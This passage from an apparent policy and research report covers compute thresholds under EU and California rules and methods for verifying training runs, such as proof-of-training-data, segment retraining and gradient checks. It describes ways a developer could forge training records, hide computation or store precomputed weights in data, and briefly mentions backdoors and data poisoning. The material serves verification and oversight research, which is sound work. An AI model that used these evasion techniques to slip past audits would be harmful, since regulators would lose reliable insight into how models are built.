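| Writing the synthetic text that it discarded | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably not |
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning | 1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
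| Student's total | | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

In the EU, the student is over the threshold only because the discarded text counts. Without that text, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴. A verifier who checked only the data that the student trained on would reach the wrong legal conclusion even if every figure were right. In California and New York, the student is far below the threshold. Even if those states counted all the synthetic text, the student's total would be less than a sixth of the limit.

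If the developer publishes the synthetic dataset, the EU no longer counts the computation used to generate it. The student's total then apparently falls to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the student and the work behind it are the same. If the developer instead buys the text from another company and keeps it private, the EU still counts the computation, but the developer has to estimate it without knowing the size of the other company's model.

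### Distillation as a legal loophole

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine ways to make a model more capable without much more training computation. One way is to reuse an existing model, for instance by distilling it. They worry that a student model could match or exceed its teacher's capabilities while staying below a threshold that ordinary training would have crossed. When they wrote, neither the AI Act nor a US executive order, now lapsed, made clear whether to count the computation behind a reused model that was itself below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines have since excluded the computation used to train the teacher.

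They recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times when calculating the computation of a model built this way. In the example above, the largest adjustment would raise the student's own 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 7 × 10²⁵, well over the EU's threshold but still under California's.

The advantage of this approach is that the regulator only needs to know that there was a teacher. The weakness is the factor. Pistillo and Villalobos say their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. A single multiplier also doesn't account for how much the benefit varied between students in the previous section's experiments.

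The loophole is more serious when the teacher is unreleased, because the public sees only the student. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's SB 53 applies to companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold. The teacher in the example took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the state can still regulate its developer, but the student is not a covered model.

In the EU, the treatment of a teacher model depends on whether its developer has placed it "on the market". According to the European Commission, this can include using a model internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. A teacher that generates training data for a commercial student model arguably qualifies. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the AI Act exempts their in-house models.

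Fine-tuning was another loophole, since a developer could train a model to just below a threshold and then improve it. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improved performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it used 14.4% as much computation as the original training, and they suggested counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15%. California's rule is stricter because it has no such minimum. The developer in the example used about 17%, so its fine-tuning would count either way.

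### Counting the whole project

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) say developers should count everything they spend on developing a model. They are responding partly to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose guidance would count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and abandoned versions of a model. They argue that if the law counted only the final run, developers would move as much work as possible into activities that don't count.

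Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 had learned from. They would count that training, along with the computation spent on preparing datasets and on training versions of a model that the developer rejected. For the developer in the example, this gives 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times the EU's total and enough to pass California's threshold. These totals would not suit compute accounting, because they count a teacher model's training more than once when several models learned from it.

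Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the data, and the computation behind free and open resources made by others. They suggest that regulators still count the computation behind a resource if the same developer released it shortly before starting on the new model, for instance in the previous six months. This would stop a developer from publishing its own synthetic data just to avoid counting the computation used to generate it. The EU's guidelines seem to allow this.

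One objection to such a broad count is that it takes a lot of work to produce and has no clear boundary. A company's general research may contribute to ten models or to none. The European Commission concedes that nobody could write a complete list of what to include. Its rules count computation spent on discarded samples but not on failed experiments in generating data, so it is unclear whether to count a batch from which the developer kept almost nothing.

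Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas will remain. They would let developers estimate what they can't measure, as companies do when they report the fair value of an asset. A developer that bought text from another company, for example, could estimate the computation from the price. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because the developer knows what it paid even when it doesn't know the size of the other company's model. Each threshold would catch some projects that the other misses, since machine-written data are cheap but take a lot of computation, while people's work is expensive and takes none.

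Each developer would also have to write an itemised report that auditors could check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. This answers the complaint about ambiguity better than the one about cost, since writing and auditing the report would both cost money. But an itemised report would be much more useful to a verifier than a single total. If the developer in the example reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for writing synthetic text, the verifier could ask for a sample of that text, including the discarded part, and regenerate it. With only a total of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier wouldn't know what to ask for.

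### Whether the total still indicates ability

Even a complete count may be a poor measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argues that training computation was a reasonable guide when pre-training made up 90 to 99% of it. Developers now use a growing share for other activities, and some activities can improve a model far more per FLOP than others.

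The article compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard maths problems. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training, though part of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. According to the article, the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference. The EU and California both add the two kinds of training together, so their totals don't show this difference in effect.

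Some of the work is also hard to include in any total. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained partly on practice tasks that other models had generated, along with tools and marking schemes. Synthetic text usually takes less computation than in the example above. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much computation as pre-training the model, and Epoch AI considers even that relatively extreme. Epoch AI's published estimates leave out synthetic data, so they are not directly comparable with declarations made under the EU's rules.

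A model's capabilities also depend on its tools and on how much computation it can use for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual to answer can replace about 99% of a model's training computation. A count of the computation spent on training or data would not include this extra computation.

Thresholds also become outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens of models would probably exceed the EU's limit within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments. If the Commission raised the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP, the student in the example would no longer be covered, but the whole project would still exceed it.

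Epoch AI's article still suggests using total computation to choose which models to examine, and then testing those models to judge how dangerous they are. Auditors can check the total after training, and the most capable models will probably still come from the largest projects. An error of 30% would matter little when choosing models to examine, but a larger omission could mean that nobody examines a model at all. In the example, California's count for the student model is about a nineteenth of the whole project's computation.

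## The 2023 proof-of-training-data tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

The EU and California both set thresholds for the computation used in the main training run, so a developer could appear to stay below them by declaring less text than it trained on. Choi and colleagues designed a protocol to catch this, called proof-of-training-data, in which a developer gives a verifier evidence of which data produced a given set of weights. They tested it on GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models.

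### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

The method began with *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to help a company prove that it owns a stolen model, or check that others did the part of its training it paid them to do. In both cases, whoever trains the model logs the batches used at each step and saves regular checkpoints. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the results match. A thief has the final weights but no log, and Jia and colleagues argued that inventing one by working backwards from those weights would take at least as much computation as the training.

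Researchers soon found ways to forge a log with less computation. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described attacks that start from made-up checkpoints and slightly alter the training examples until each checkpoint seems to lead to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that the scheme was still open to forgery.

Proving ownership of a model is also easier than proving compliance with regulation. A thief gains little from a forgery that takes more computation than training a new model, so Jia and colleagues tried to prevent only forgeries that take less computation than honest training. A developer evading a legal limit might be willing to use more, so Choi and colleagues want their protocol to stop any forgery that a developer could feasibly compute.

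### Uniqueness and faithfulness

In the formal problem, a developer trains a model on an ordered dataset, obtains final weights, and gives a verifier a training record with the data, settings and checkpoints. The verifier must, with high probability, accept a true record and reject any record that names a different dataset.

Choi and colleagues break this down into two conditions. Uniqueness means the developer can't find another dataset that would produce the same final weights if training were run honestly. Without it, a developer could present a training record in which every step is valid, even though the model was trained on different data. Faithfulness means the verifier can tell when the reported checkpoints could not have come from training on the declared data.

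The check must also use much less computation than the training, so the verifier will almost certainly miss a record that is wrong about only a few texts. Choi and colleagues focus on records that are wrong about a substantial share of the data. They don't prove that their protocol meets the formal definition, and they present it as a set of heuristics for others to attack and improve.

### Retraining a segment

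Segment retraining gives the strongest evidence. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, trains on the declared data in the declared order, and compares the result with the checkpoint that the developer reported for the end of the segment:

- error = distance between retrained and reported weights ÷ average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the weights. Dividing by the average movement puts all segments on the same scale, because weights move much further in some segments than in others. An error of zero means the two results are identical. If both had moved equally far but in unrelated directions, at right angles to each other, the error would be about 1.4. Honest repeats give a small error because of rounding, so the verifier compares several of them to set a tolerance.

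Retraining every segment would take as much compute as the original run. The verifier therefore needs tests that take less compute and that it can apply to all the segments, partly to decide which ones to retrain.

### Memorisation after each segment

For a while after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar texts that it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with a simple score:

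- memorisation of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on that text

The held-out texts come from the same dataset, but the developer keeps them out of training. A positive score means the model predicts this text better than it predicts the average held-out text. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the verifier also looks at how much the score rises from one checkpoint to the next. The rise should be largest when the segment between the two checkpoints contains the text.

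In the GPT-2 run, average memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then gradually faded. The same pattern appeared in Pythia and was clearer in larger models. In the billion-parameter Pythia, it was visible from a sample of only 0.1% of the data. In the smallest Pythia, with 70 million parameters, it was hard to see by the end of training. A checkpoint that the developer made up without training on the declared data should not show the pattern.

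The same scores give an upper limit on how much declared data the developer left out. The verifier finds the jump below which the lowest 10% of held-out texts fall. Few texts from the segment should fall below this line if the model trained on them. Texts that the developer left out behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them will fall below it. This gives:

- share left out ≤ share of the segment's texts below the line ÷ share of held-out texts below the line

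For example, if 2% of the segment's texts fall below the line, the developer left out at most 20% of the segment's texts. The true figure may be much lower, because some texts the model trained on will also fall below the line.

### A random seed made from the data

A developer could try to break uniqueness by choosing starting weights close to the final ones, or by crafting or reordering data to steer the updates towards them. Choi and colleagues prevent both by taking the starting weights and the data order out of the developer's hands. The developer hashes every text, joins the hashes together with a short number of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

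- seed = hash(hash of text 1, hash of text 2, …, hash of last text, chosen number)

Public random-number generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the data. The last texts in that order become the held-out set. The chosen number lets an honest developer repeat an experiment on the same data with different random choices. The verifier needs only the hashes of the texts to recompute the seed.

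The verifier rejects the record if the reported starting weights don't match the generated ones. To test the declared data order statistically, it samples texts from a segment and counts how many have a memorisation jump above the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, about half the sampled texts would be above the median, and 70 or more out of 100 would be above it only about once in 25,000 tests.

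Crafted data fail because inserting them changes the weights they were designed for. To design a text that pushes the weights in a particular direction, the developer has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. But inserting the text changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data, so the model would reach the text with different weights from the ones the developer had planned for. Choi and colleagues concede that someone might one day create data that steer a run whatever its weights, but they know of no way to do it.

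The seed also stops a developer from hiding earlier training in the starting weights, because the generator produces untrained weights. The developer could only try seeds until one happened to produce weights close to those of its trained model, and all 124 million of GPT-2's weights would have to be close.

A subtler forgery would use a genuinely random start from which honest training on the false dataset happened to reach the desired weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is very unlikely. The units inside a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ such arrangements. Rearranging the starting weights rearranges the final weights in the same way, and every arrangement is equally likely as a start. If the corresponding end points are far apart, training from a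 random start has almost no chance of finishing near a particular one. Simple linear models don't meet this condition because they reach the same solution from any start, so the seed would not protect them. For large networks, Choi and colleagues leave open which assumptions would guarantee that the end points are far apart.

The seed depends on data that exist before training starts, so the scheme does not cover reinforcement learning.

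### The full procedure and its cost

The verifier first confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question, recomputes the seed and compares the starting weights. For each segment, it then tests the data order and uses a 1% sample to calculate the limit on omitted data. It checks that the loss on held-out texts changes smoothly, and that the weights moved about as far as in nearby segments. It retrains any segment that looks odd, plus a few chosen at random. The random choices are essential because a developer might add data to every segment, and the weights would then move too far in all of them without any segment standing out.

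If the verifier retrains no segments, these tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original run. The verifier calculates losses four times, each time on texts equal to 1% of the data: on the segment's sample at the checkpoints before and after it, on a held-out sample, and on a sample from the whole dataset. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. For the GPT-2 run, this is about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Each retrained segment adds 5.6%, so a verifier who retrained three of the 18 segments would use about 18% as much computation as the original run.

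### Forged and incomplete records

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, making slightly less than one pass through it. Each of the run's 18 segments covered roughly 490 million tokens. They also used the published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. Pythia suits this kind of test because its developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data.

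One forgery joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. The record then omits everything the second run learned before the join, along with the computation behind it. When the researchers joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, the weights moved much further at the join than in other segments. A second sign was that memorisation of earlier segments, which fades gradually in an honest run, stopped abruptly at the join.

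A developer might try to disguise the join by inserting checkpoints that are weighted averages of the two sets of weights, so that the record shows several small changes instead of one large one. The researchers found that this could make the loss on held-out texts look normal. But the inserted checkpoints had not been trained on any data, and the memorisation test needed only a 1% sample to expose them. The test also worked on the billion-parameter Pythia.

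The researchers also secretly left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data and estimated an upper limit on the share missing. The limit was close to the truth for honest segments and noticeably higher even when only 5% was missing. It was also useful for the two larger Pythia models but too loose for the 70-million-parameter one. For the billion-parameter model, the limit stayed at about 5% for honest training even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints, so developers of larger models might not need to save checkpoints so often. A high limit does not prove that data are missing, but it gives the verifier a reason to retrain the segment. Omissions matter for compute accounting because a developer can claim that compute was used to train on the omitted data when it was used for other work.

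### Undeclared data

A developer can hide computation directly by training on extra data it doesn't declare, and the low-compute memorisation tests fail to detect this. Choi and colleagues picked the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run and trained on 50% more web text than they reported, or on 5% more data consisting of code from GitHub. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, because the model had trained on all the declared texts and the verifier had no copies of the undeclared ones to test.

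Retraining did expose the extra data. When the researchers repeated the segment with only the declared texts, the resulting weights were further from the reported checkpoint than honest repeats were from one another. The extra data also made the weights move further during the segment, so a verifier would have known which segment to check. In a second experiment, on the smallest Pythia model, retraining detected an addition of 1/32 (about 3%) of a segment's data.

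But 50% more data in one segment is only 2.8% more computation for the whole run, about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. To hide a large amount, a developer must either put a great deal of extra data into a few segments, which makes the weights move suspiciously far, or spread it over many segments, which makes a random check more likely to find it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking outsourced training, give the exact odds for a random check:

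- chance of picking at least one altered segment = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

Here N is the number of segments, k is the number the developer altered, s is the number the verifier retrains, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A verifier that retrains three of 18 segments can choose them in 816 ways. If the developer altered one segment, the verifier has a 3 in 18 chance of picking it, or 17%. If the developer altered nine, 84 of the 816 choices miss all of them, so the chance of detection is about 90%.

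| Altered segments out of 18 | Extra computation for the whole run, with 50% more data in each | Chance that three random segments include an altered one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 44% |
| 6 | 17% | 73% |
| 9 | 25% | 90% |
| 18 | 50% | 100% |

These odds assume that the verifier picks the segments only after the developer has committed to the record, and that retraining always exposes an altered segment. Retraining a fourth segment would raise the chance of detecting at least one of nine altered segments to 96%. A single altered segment is much harder to find at random. Retraining 17 of the 18 segments would still leave a 6% chance of missing it.

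This weakness is tolerable for a rule about total computation. An extra 2.8% is far less than the 30% error the EU already accepts in developers' estimates. The weakness is more serious for a rule about what a model may learn, because a small amount of data can teach a model something forbidden.

### Gaps in the protocol

Choi and colleagues say a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught. Their tests also can't detect very small direct edits to the weights, or the few texts needed to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

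Combining several forgeries may defeat tests that work against each one alone. A developer that replaced declared text with undeclared text could keep the weights moving a normal distance. The limit on omitted data might still reveal the missing text, but Choi and colleagues did not test every combination. They also suggest that a developer could use a lower learning rate than it declared. Each update would then move the weights less, which could mask the effect of extra data. Retraining a segment at the declared rate should still give different weights, but the verifier would have less reason to choose that segment. Nobody had shown whether a developer could do this without harming the model.

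Choi and colleagues leave secrecy to future work and point to the trusted cluster that Shavit proposed.

The verifier would also need a sizeable cluster for retraining, since one eighteenth of GPT-3's training would keep a single H100 busy for over six months even at its full theoretical speed. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick a piece of that segment, and the two could repeat the process until the piece was small enough for the verifier to retrain.

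### Controlling hardware randomness

Small additions would be much easier to detect if an honest repeat gave exactly the same weights, since the verifier could then reject any difference. Rounding differences between types of chip normally prevent this. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to get identical results from different chips. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's results to 32 bits. Two chips usually round to the same number, but occasionally a result is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and the other rounds down. The developer therefore logs its rounding decisions, and the verifier copies them in these borderline cases.

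With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights when training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step, which proof-of-learning would need to do for comparable accuracy. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The verifier used very little of the log, correcting only about 20 to 25 roundings per step.

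Identical weights also make it easy to locate a false step. The developer and the verifier each hash their checkpoints, then repeatedly halve the interval to find where the hashes first differ. For a run of 18,000 steps with a hash at every step, 15 comparisons would be enough. But the verifier must first repeat the whole run, which Choi and colleagues were trying to avoid. Srivastava and colleagues defend their own approach by pointing out that the memorisation tests assume a model temporarily overfits its recent data, which may not always be true.

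Exact repetition now works on much larger runs. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using roughly 600 times as much computation as the GPT-2 run. They used RepOps, a software library introduced in *Verde* (2025), which fixes the order of additions and other choices that affect rounding, so that different types of chip give the same result to the last bit. Anyone can repeat any of the run's 80,957 steps on a single ordinary machine and compare hashes. Training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software on the same 48 H100s. Donaghy and colleagues argue that only exact methods can rule out backdoors, because Choi and colleagues' statistical tests could miss the few texts that a backdoor needs.

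*Hawkeye* (2026) could spare developers this slowdown. It reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, so the developer can keep its usual software. The verifier only needs to know which chip the developer used.

### Checking single steps and gradients

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) kept the tolerance but changed what the verifier compares. In *PoTS*, the verifier checks individual training steps by repeating only the update to the model's last layer or last few layers. In a single step, the last layer receives the same update whether or not the earlier layers change, so the verifier can save work by freezing the earlier ones. The check was up to three times faster than the training step.

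Seddik and colleagues tested the check by fine-tuning four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In most of them, it detected a false batch when 10% of the batch's texts contained a backdoor. A second experiment is more relevant to hidden computation. The developer reported one step but secretly took up to three more, and the check detected this every time. With three hidden steps, the mismatch was more than three times as large as with one false step. The method needs the weights from before and after each step it checks, because it becomes less accurate over longer intervals. It also assumes that both parties use the same hardware, and Seddik and colleagues have not tried it on pre-training.

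In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients instead of weights. A gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, a batch of data would change each weight. The verifier repeats an interval of training, then calculates gradients on the same batch for its own weights and the developer's. Before training begins, honest repeats on different chips establish the normal range of differences. The verifier compares the whole distribution of differences with this range, since an average could hide a large change to a few weights.

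The researchers tested targeted attacks in which the provider mixed a little undeclared training into the declared updates to change particular predictions. On a four-billion-parameter model, 86% of these attacks succeeded, both with no check and against a memorisation test modelled on Choi and colleagues' work. This fits the earlier finding that memorisation can't reveal undeclared data. Comparing weights stopped every attack when the verifier repeated one step at a time, but 31% succeeded when it checked at intervals of 400 steps, and all succeeded at 2,000. No attack succeeded against the gradient comparison, even at 2,000 steps. Choi and colleagues' segments were 1,000 steps long, so their retraining test might also miss manipulations this small, although hiding a large amount of computation would usually change the weights much more.

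Su and colleagues designed OVIG for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. In their test on a small part of the model, with about 25 million weights, OVIG added 14.3% to the cost of training when a committee of five verifiers repeated 5% of the 2,000-step intervals. OVIG does not keep the training data secret from the verifiers.

### Choosing where to look

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier chooses which segments to retrain partly by looking for unusual weight movements. Xia and colleagues measured how much this kind of guidance helps. In their system, the provider records the loss and the size of the update at every step and commits to these records before the verifier draws its sample. The verifier then concentrates on the 15% of steps that look most unusual, but also samples some of the rest.

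They altered five steps in each of several 200-step runs on a seven-billion-parameter model. When they quadrupled the learning rate, three of the five altered steps were among the most unusual 15%. The verifier needed to sample 19 steps for a 90% chance of picking an altered one, compared with 74 if it chose entirely at random. When they skipped updates instead, the altered steps rarely looked unusual, and in two of the three runs the verifier needed 92 samples. Guiding checks toward unusual steps can therefore be worse than choosing at random if a developer can make its changes look ordinary, for example by disguising the learning rate, as Choi and colleagues feared. A verifier would do well to keep a good share of its checks random.

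Xia and colleagues also exactly repeated 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using matching hardware and software. At seven billion parameters, the settings and records needed for this made training 13 to 50% slower. A successful audit shows that the checked steps follow from the declared data and code. Xia and colleagues caution that it does not establish how much computation the provider used. Declared code that did no real training and only copied out stored results would also pass.

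## Precomputed results stored in training data

Segment retraining can reproduce the reported checkpoint even if the declared code doesn't train anything. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with values stored in the "data", so a rerun copies the same values.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a training run, including the model's design, settings and data. This holds only if the verifier knows that the code is real training code, which checking hashes doesn't help establish. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes an auditing system for fine-tuning, distinguishes the integrity of the stored files from the correctness of the computation. A program that copies precomputed results from its training data can pass both tests,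 because its files are unaltered and it copies the results correctly.

Honestly repeating a computation usually introduces small rounding differences, which a copied result may lack. A perfect match would therefore be suspicious, unless the developer had used one of the newer methods that make honest repeats identical.

### What the developer would gain

Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 17 hours on 1,000 H100 chips at full theoretical speed. Loading stored weights takes almost no computation, so a developer that declared this training run but loaded the weights instead could use the chips for something else during those hours.

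But someone must already have computed the stored weights, so the developer gains only a difference:

- computation freed for hidden work = computation declared − computation spent on the stored results in monitored data centres

If the developer trained the model honestly in a monitored data centre, the difference is zero. The developer gains only if it did that work outside the account, claims one result several times, or can fabricate a plausible result with little computation.

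The undeclared computation behind precomputed results could be done in a secret data centre or before monitoring began. Results from before monitoring are limited in number, and each frees only as much computation as it originally took. A secret data centre could do the forbidden work directly, so storing its results for use elsewhere would mainly help a developer whose secret chips were poorly suited to that work, for instance because they were spread over many small sites.

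A developer could free much more computation by claiming the same result repeatedly. If it trained the model once and declared ten such runs, it would free nine-tenths of the declared computation, or 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The verifier would have to look for duplicates among the declarations. Repetition can also occur within a run. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for testing whether saved snapshots look like genuine training, limits the share of steps that can repeat the corresponding step in the previous pass through the data.

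A developer might fabricate a result with little computation by training on a tenth of the declared data and inventing the remaining checkpoints. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the checkpoints with scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls with more parameters and data. A model trained on a tenth of the declared data should have a higher loss than these laws predict for the full amount. But the laws are imprecise and may not hold for unusual models. The verifier could also check whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data, but Su and colleagues caution that such evidence alone does not establish that the provider followed the declared process.

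A ban on large undeclared workloads would remove most of these opportunities. The developer would have nowhere to compute results outside the declared workloads, so a forgery would be worth making only if it took less computation than the declared run. Baker and colleagues note that this brings the problem closer to proof-of-learning. The verifier must still confirm that none of the declared workloads is being used to produce a forgery.

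There is some circularity here, because a verifier enforces the ban on undeclared work through compute accounting, which is only as reliable as the declarations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explicitly assumes that the declared computation ran and notes that a power meter can't confirm this. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), power measurements limit hidden computation much more tightly once the verifier can rerun the declared work. But a rerun that only copies stored results can't provide that reassurance, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the code trains a model.

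### Restricting the form of the code

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier accept only training code with the structure of gradient descent:

- g(i) = gradient of the loss at weights W(i), on data batch X(i)
- W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

The second line requires each change to the weights to be a simple function, u, of the current and earlier gradients. The developer submits the code as separate functions. The forward pass and loss function read a batch of data and the weights, and return the loss. The backward pass calculates the gradient. The update rule, u, receives only gradients and returns the change to the weights.

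The verifier's own program connects these functions and otherwise isolates each one. The update rule therefore has no access to the data and can't copy weights from it. To stop the developer from writing the weights into the update rule, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting its length, for example to 10,000 characters of Python. At 16 bits per weight, the example model takes up 20 GB, about two million times the size of that code.

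Common update rules fit within these limits. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the latest gradient. Adam, a more elaborate rule that many developers use, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, which are functions of the gradients. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also depends on the weights, so the verifier would have to allow for it, either inside the loss or as an extra term.

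A developer could write a false backward pass that returns any change they want instead of the true gradient. The verifier can guard against this by using its own code to recompute the gradient from the developer's forward pass and loss. If the two gradients agree, the developer's backward pass is correct on that batch.

Code split up in this way may run more slowly than the developer's usual code. Baker and colleagues therefore expect developers may need to submit two versions, one for inspection and one that runs at the original speed for compute accounting. The verifier would check that the two give sufficiently similar results.

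They also think this kind of malicious code is easier to find than software backdoors in general. Searching for backdoors in general means considering every input that might trigger one. Here the verifier already has the run's actual inputs, so it can rerun a random sample of them and watch for bad behaviour.

### Freedom in the forward pass and loss

The forward pass and loss function still need to read the data, and developers have good reasons to design them in different ways. Baker and colleagues mention a hypothetical loss function that pulls the model toward a stored target. The gradients would be correct and the update rule ordinary, but the run would only move the weights to values the developer already had.

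Such a run would probably leave traces. Most of its gradients might point in similar directions, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a sample of gradients is unusually similar. The model might also fail to memorise the declared texts in the normal way. Because the other functions are so constrained, the verifier can focus its remaining effort on the forward pass, for instance by having an AI model read the code.

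A verifier could go further and calculate the loss itself instead of relying on the developer's code. In ordinary pre-training, the loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to each correct next token, so the developer's code would need to return only those probabilities. This would rule out a loss with a stored target, but also some legitimate training methods. The forward pass could still treat certain inputs differently.

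Baker and colleagues also suggest replacing one component of a run and checking whether the effect is as expected. For example, the verifier could swap the declared data for other ordinary text. Real training code would learn from the new text, but code that only copies stored results would find nothing to load. A developer might add code that trains normally when the stored results are missing, but an inspector could look for that unexplained fallback. The verifier could also count the operations in a rerun. A program that only loads results uses very few, so the developer would have to pad it with useless ones.

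Baker and colleagues suggest another defence, which is to make results depend on a value that the verifier supplies during the workload. In training, the developer could commit to the data before the verifier supplies a random number for the seed, so the data couldn't contain results that depend on that number. Choi and colleagues make the seed from the data, which has a similar effect. Both defences fail if the code ignores the seed and overwrites the weights, so they also require restrictions on the code.

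Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves in a certain way, would give the strongest assurance about the code. Baker and colleagues warn that it might force developers to write code in a very restrictive style and slow their engineering.

### An illustration of the space required

The following figures are an illustration, not a reported case. The example model has 10 billion weights of two bytes each, so one checkpoint takes up 20 GB. A trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 4 TB, and the checkpoint would therefore be 0.5% of the data. If it filled one document in every 200, spread evenly through the dataset, a random sample of 1,000 documents would include five of them on average:

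- chance of including at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

To fake a whole record, the developer would need to store a checkpoint for every segment, because the verifier can choose any segment to rerun. The GPT-2 record has 18 segments, so faking it would require 18 stored checkpoints. If the record also had to include Adam's running averages, the developer would need to store two more numbers for every weight.

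| Stored in the data | Size | Share of 4 TB | Chance that 1,000 random documents include part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a checkpoint | 0.2 GB | 0.005% | 5% |
| One checkpoint | 20 GB | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 18 checkpoints | 360 GB | 9% | Almost 100% |
| 18 checkpoints with Adam's averages, also at 16 bits | 1.08 TB | 27% | Almost 100% |

Except for very small results, sampling a document that carries stored weights is thus easier than recognising it. If an inspector recognises only one such document in ten, the chance of catching the single checkpoint with a sample of 1,000 documents falls to 39%. Sampling 10,000 documents brings it back above 99%. But if the inspector also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary documents, the larger sample produces about 100 false alarms and only five correct ones.

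Disguising the stored weights with ordinary text also requires more documents. If weights made up only a tenth of each document that carried them, storing the checkpoint would take 5% of the training documents instead of 0.5%.

A stored checkpoint is much larger than the hidden content most researchers worry about. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider an attacker who poisons training data to give a model a secret behaviour. They calculate that even if a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, the attacker would need to add only 287 million tokens to a dataset of 100 trillion, or about 0.0003%. The checkpoint's share of its dataset is more than 1,000 times larger. Their pessimism about filters therefore only partly applies to stored results, because the verifier needs to find just a few of the many documents that carry them.

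### Token frequencies

Baker and colleagues list four ways to inspect data. The simplest is to count how often each token occurs and compare the counts with those expected for the declared kind of data. Ordinary English, for example, uses words such as "the" often and contains few long runs of rare characters.

In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) used token frequencies to clean web text. They calculated the average frequency of each document's tokens, on a logarithmic scale, and how much the frequencies varied, and discarded the documents furthest from the median on either measure. Filtering by the average removed documents full of blank space or strange characters, and filtering by the variation removed lists of words without sentences. Filtering a dataset of about six billion tokens took 15 minutes, compared with 216 GPU-hours for a method that used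 a language model.

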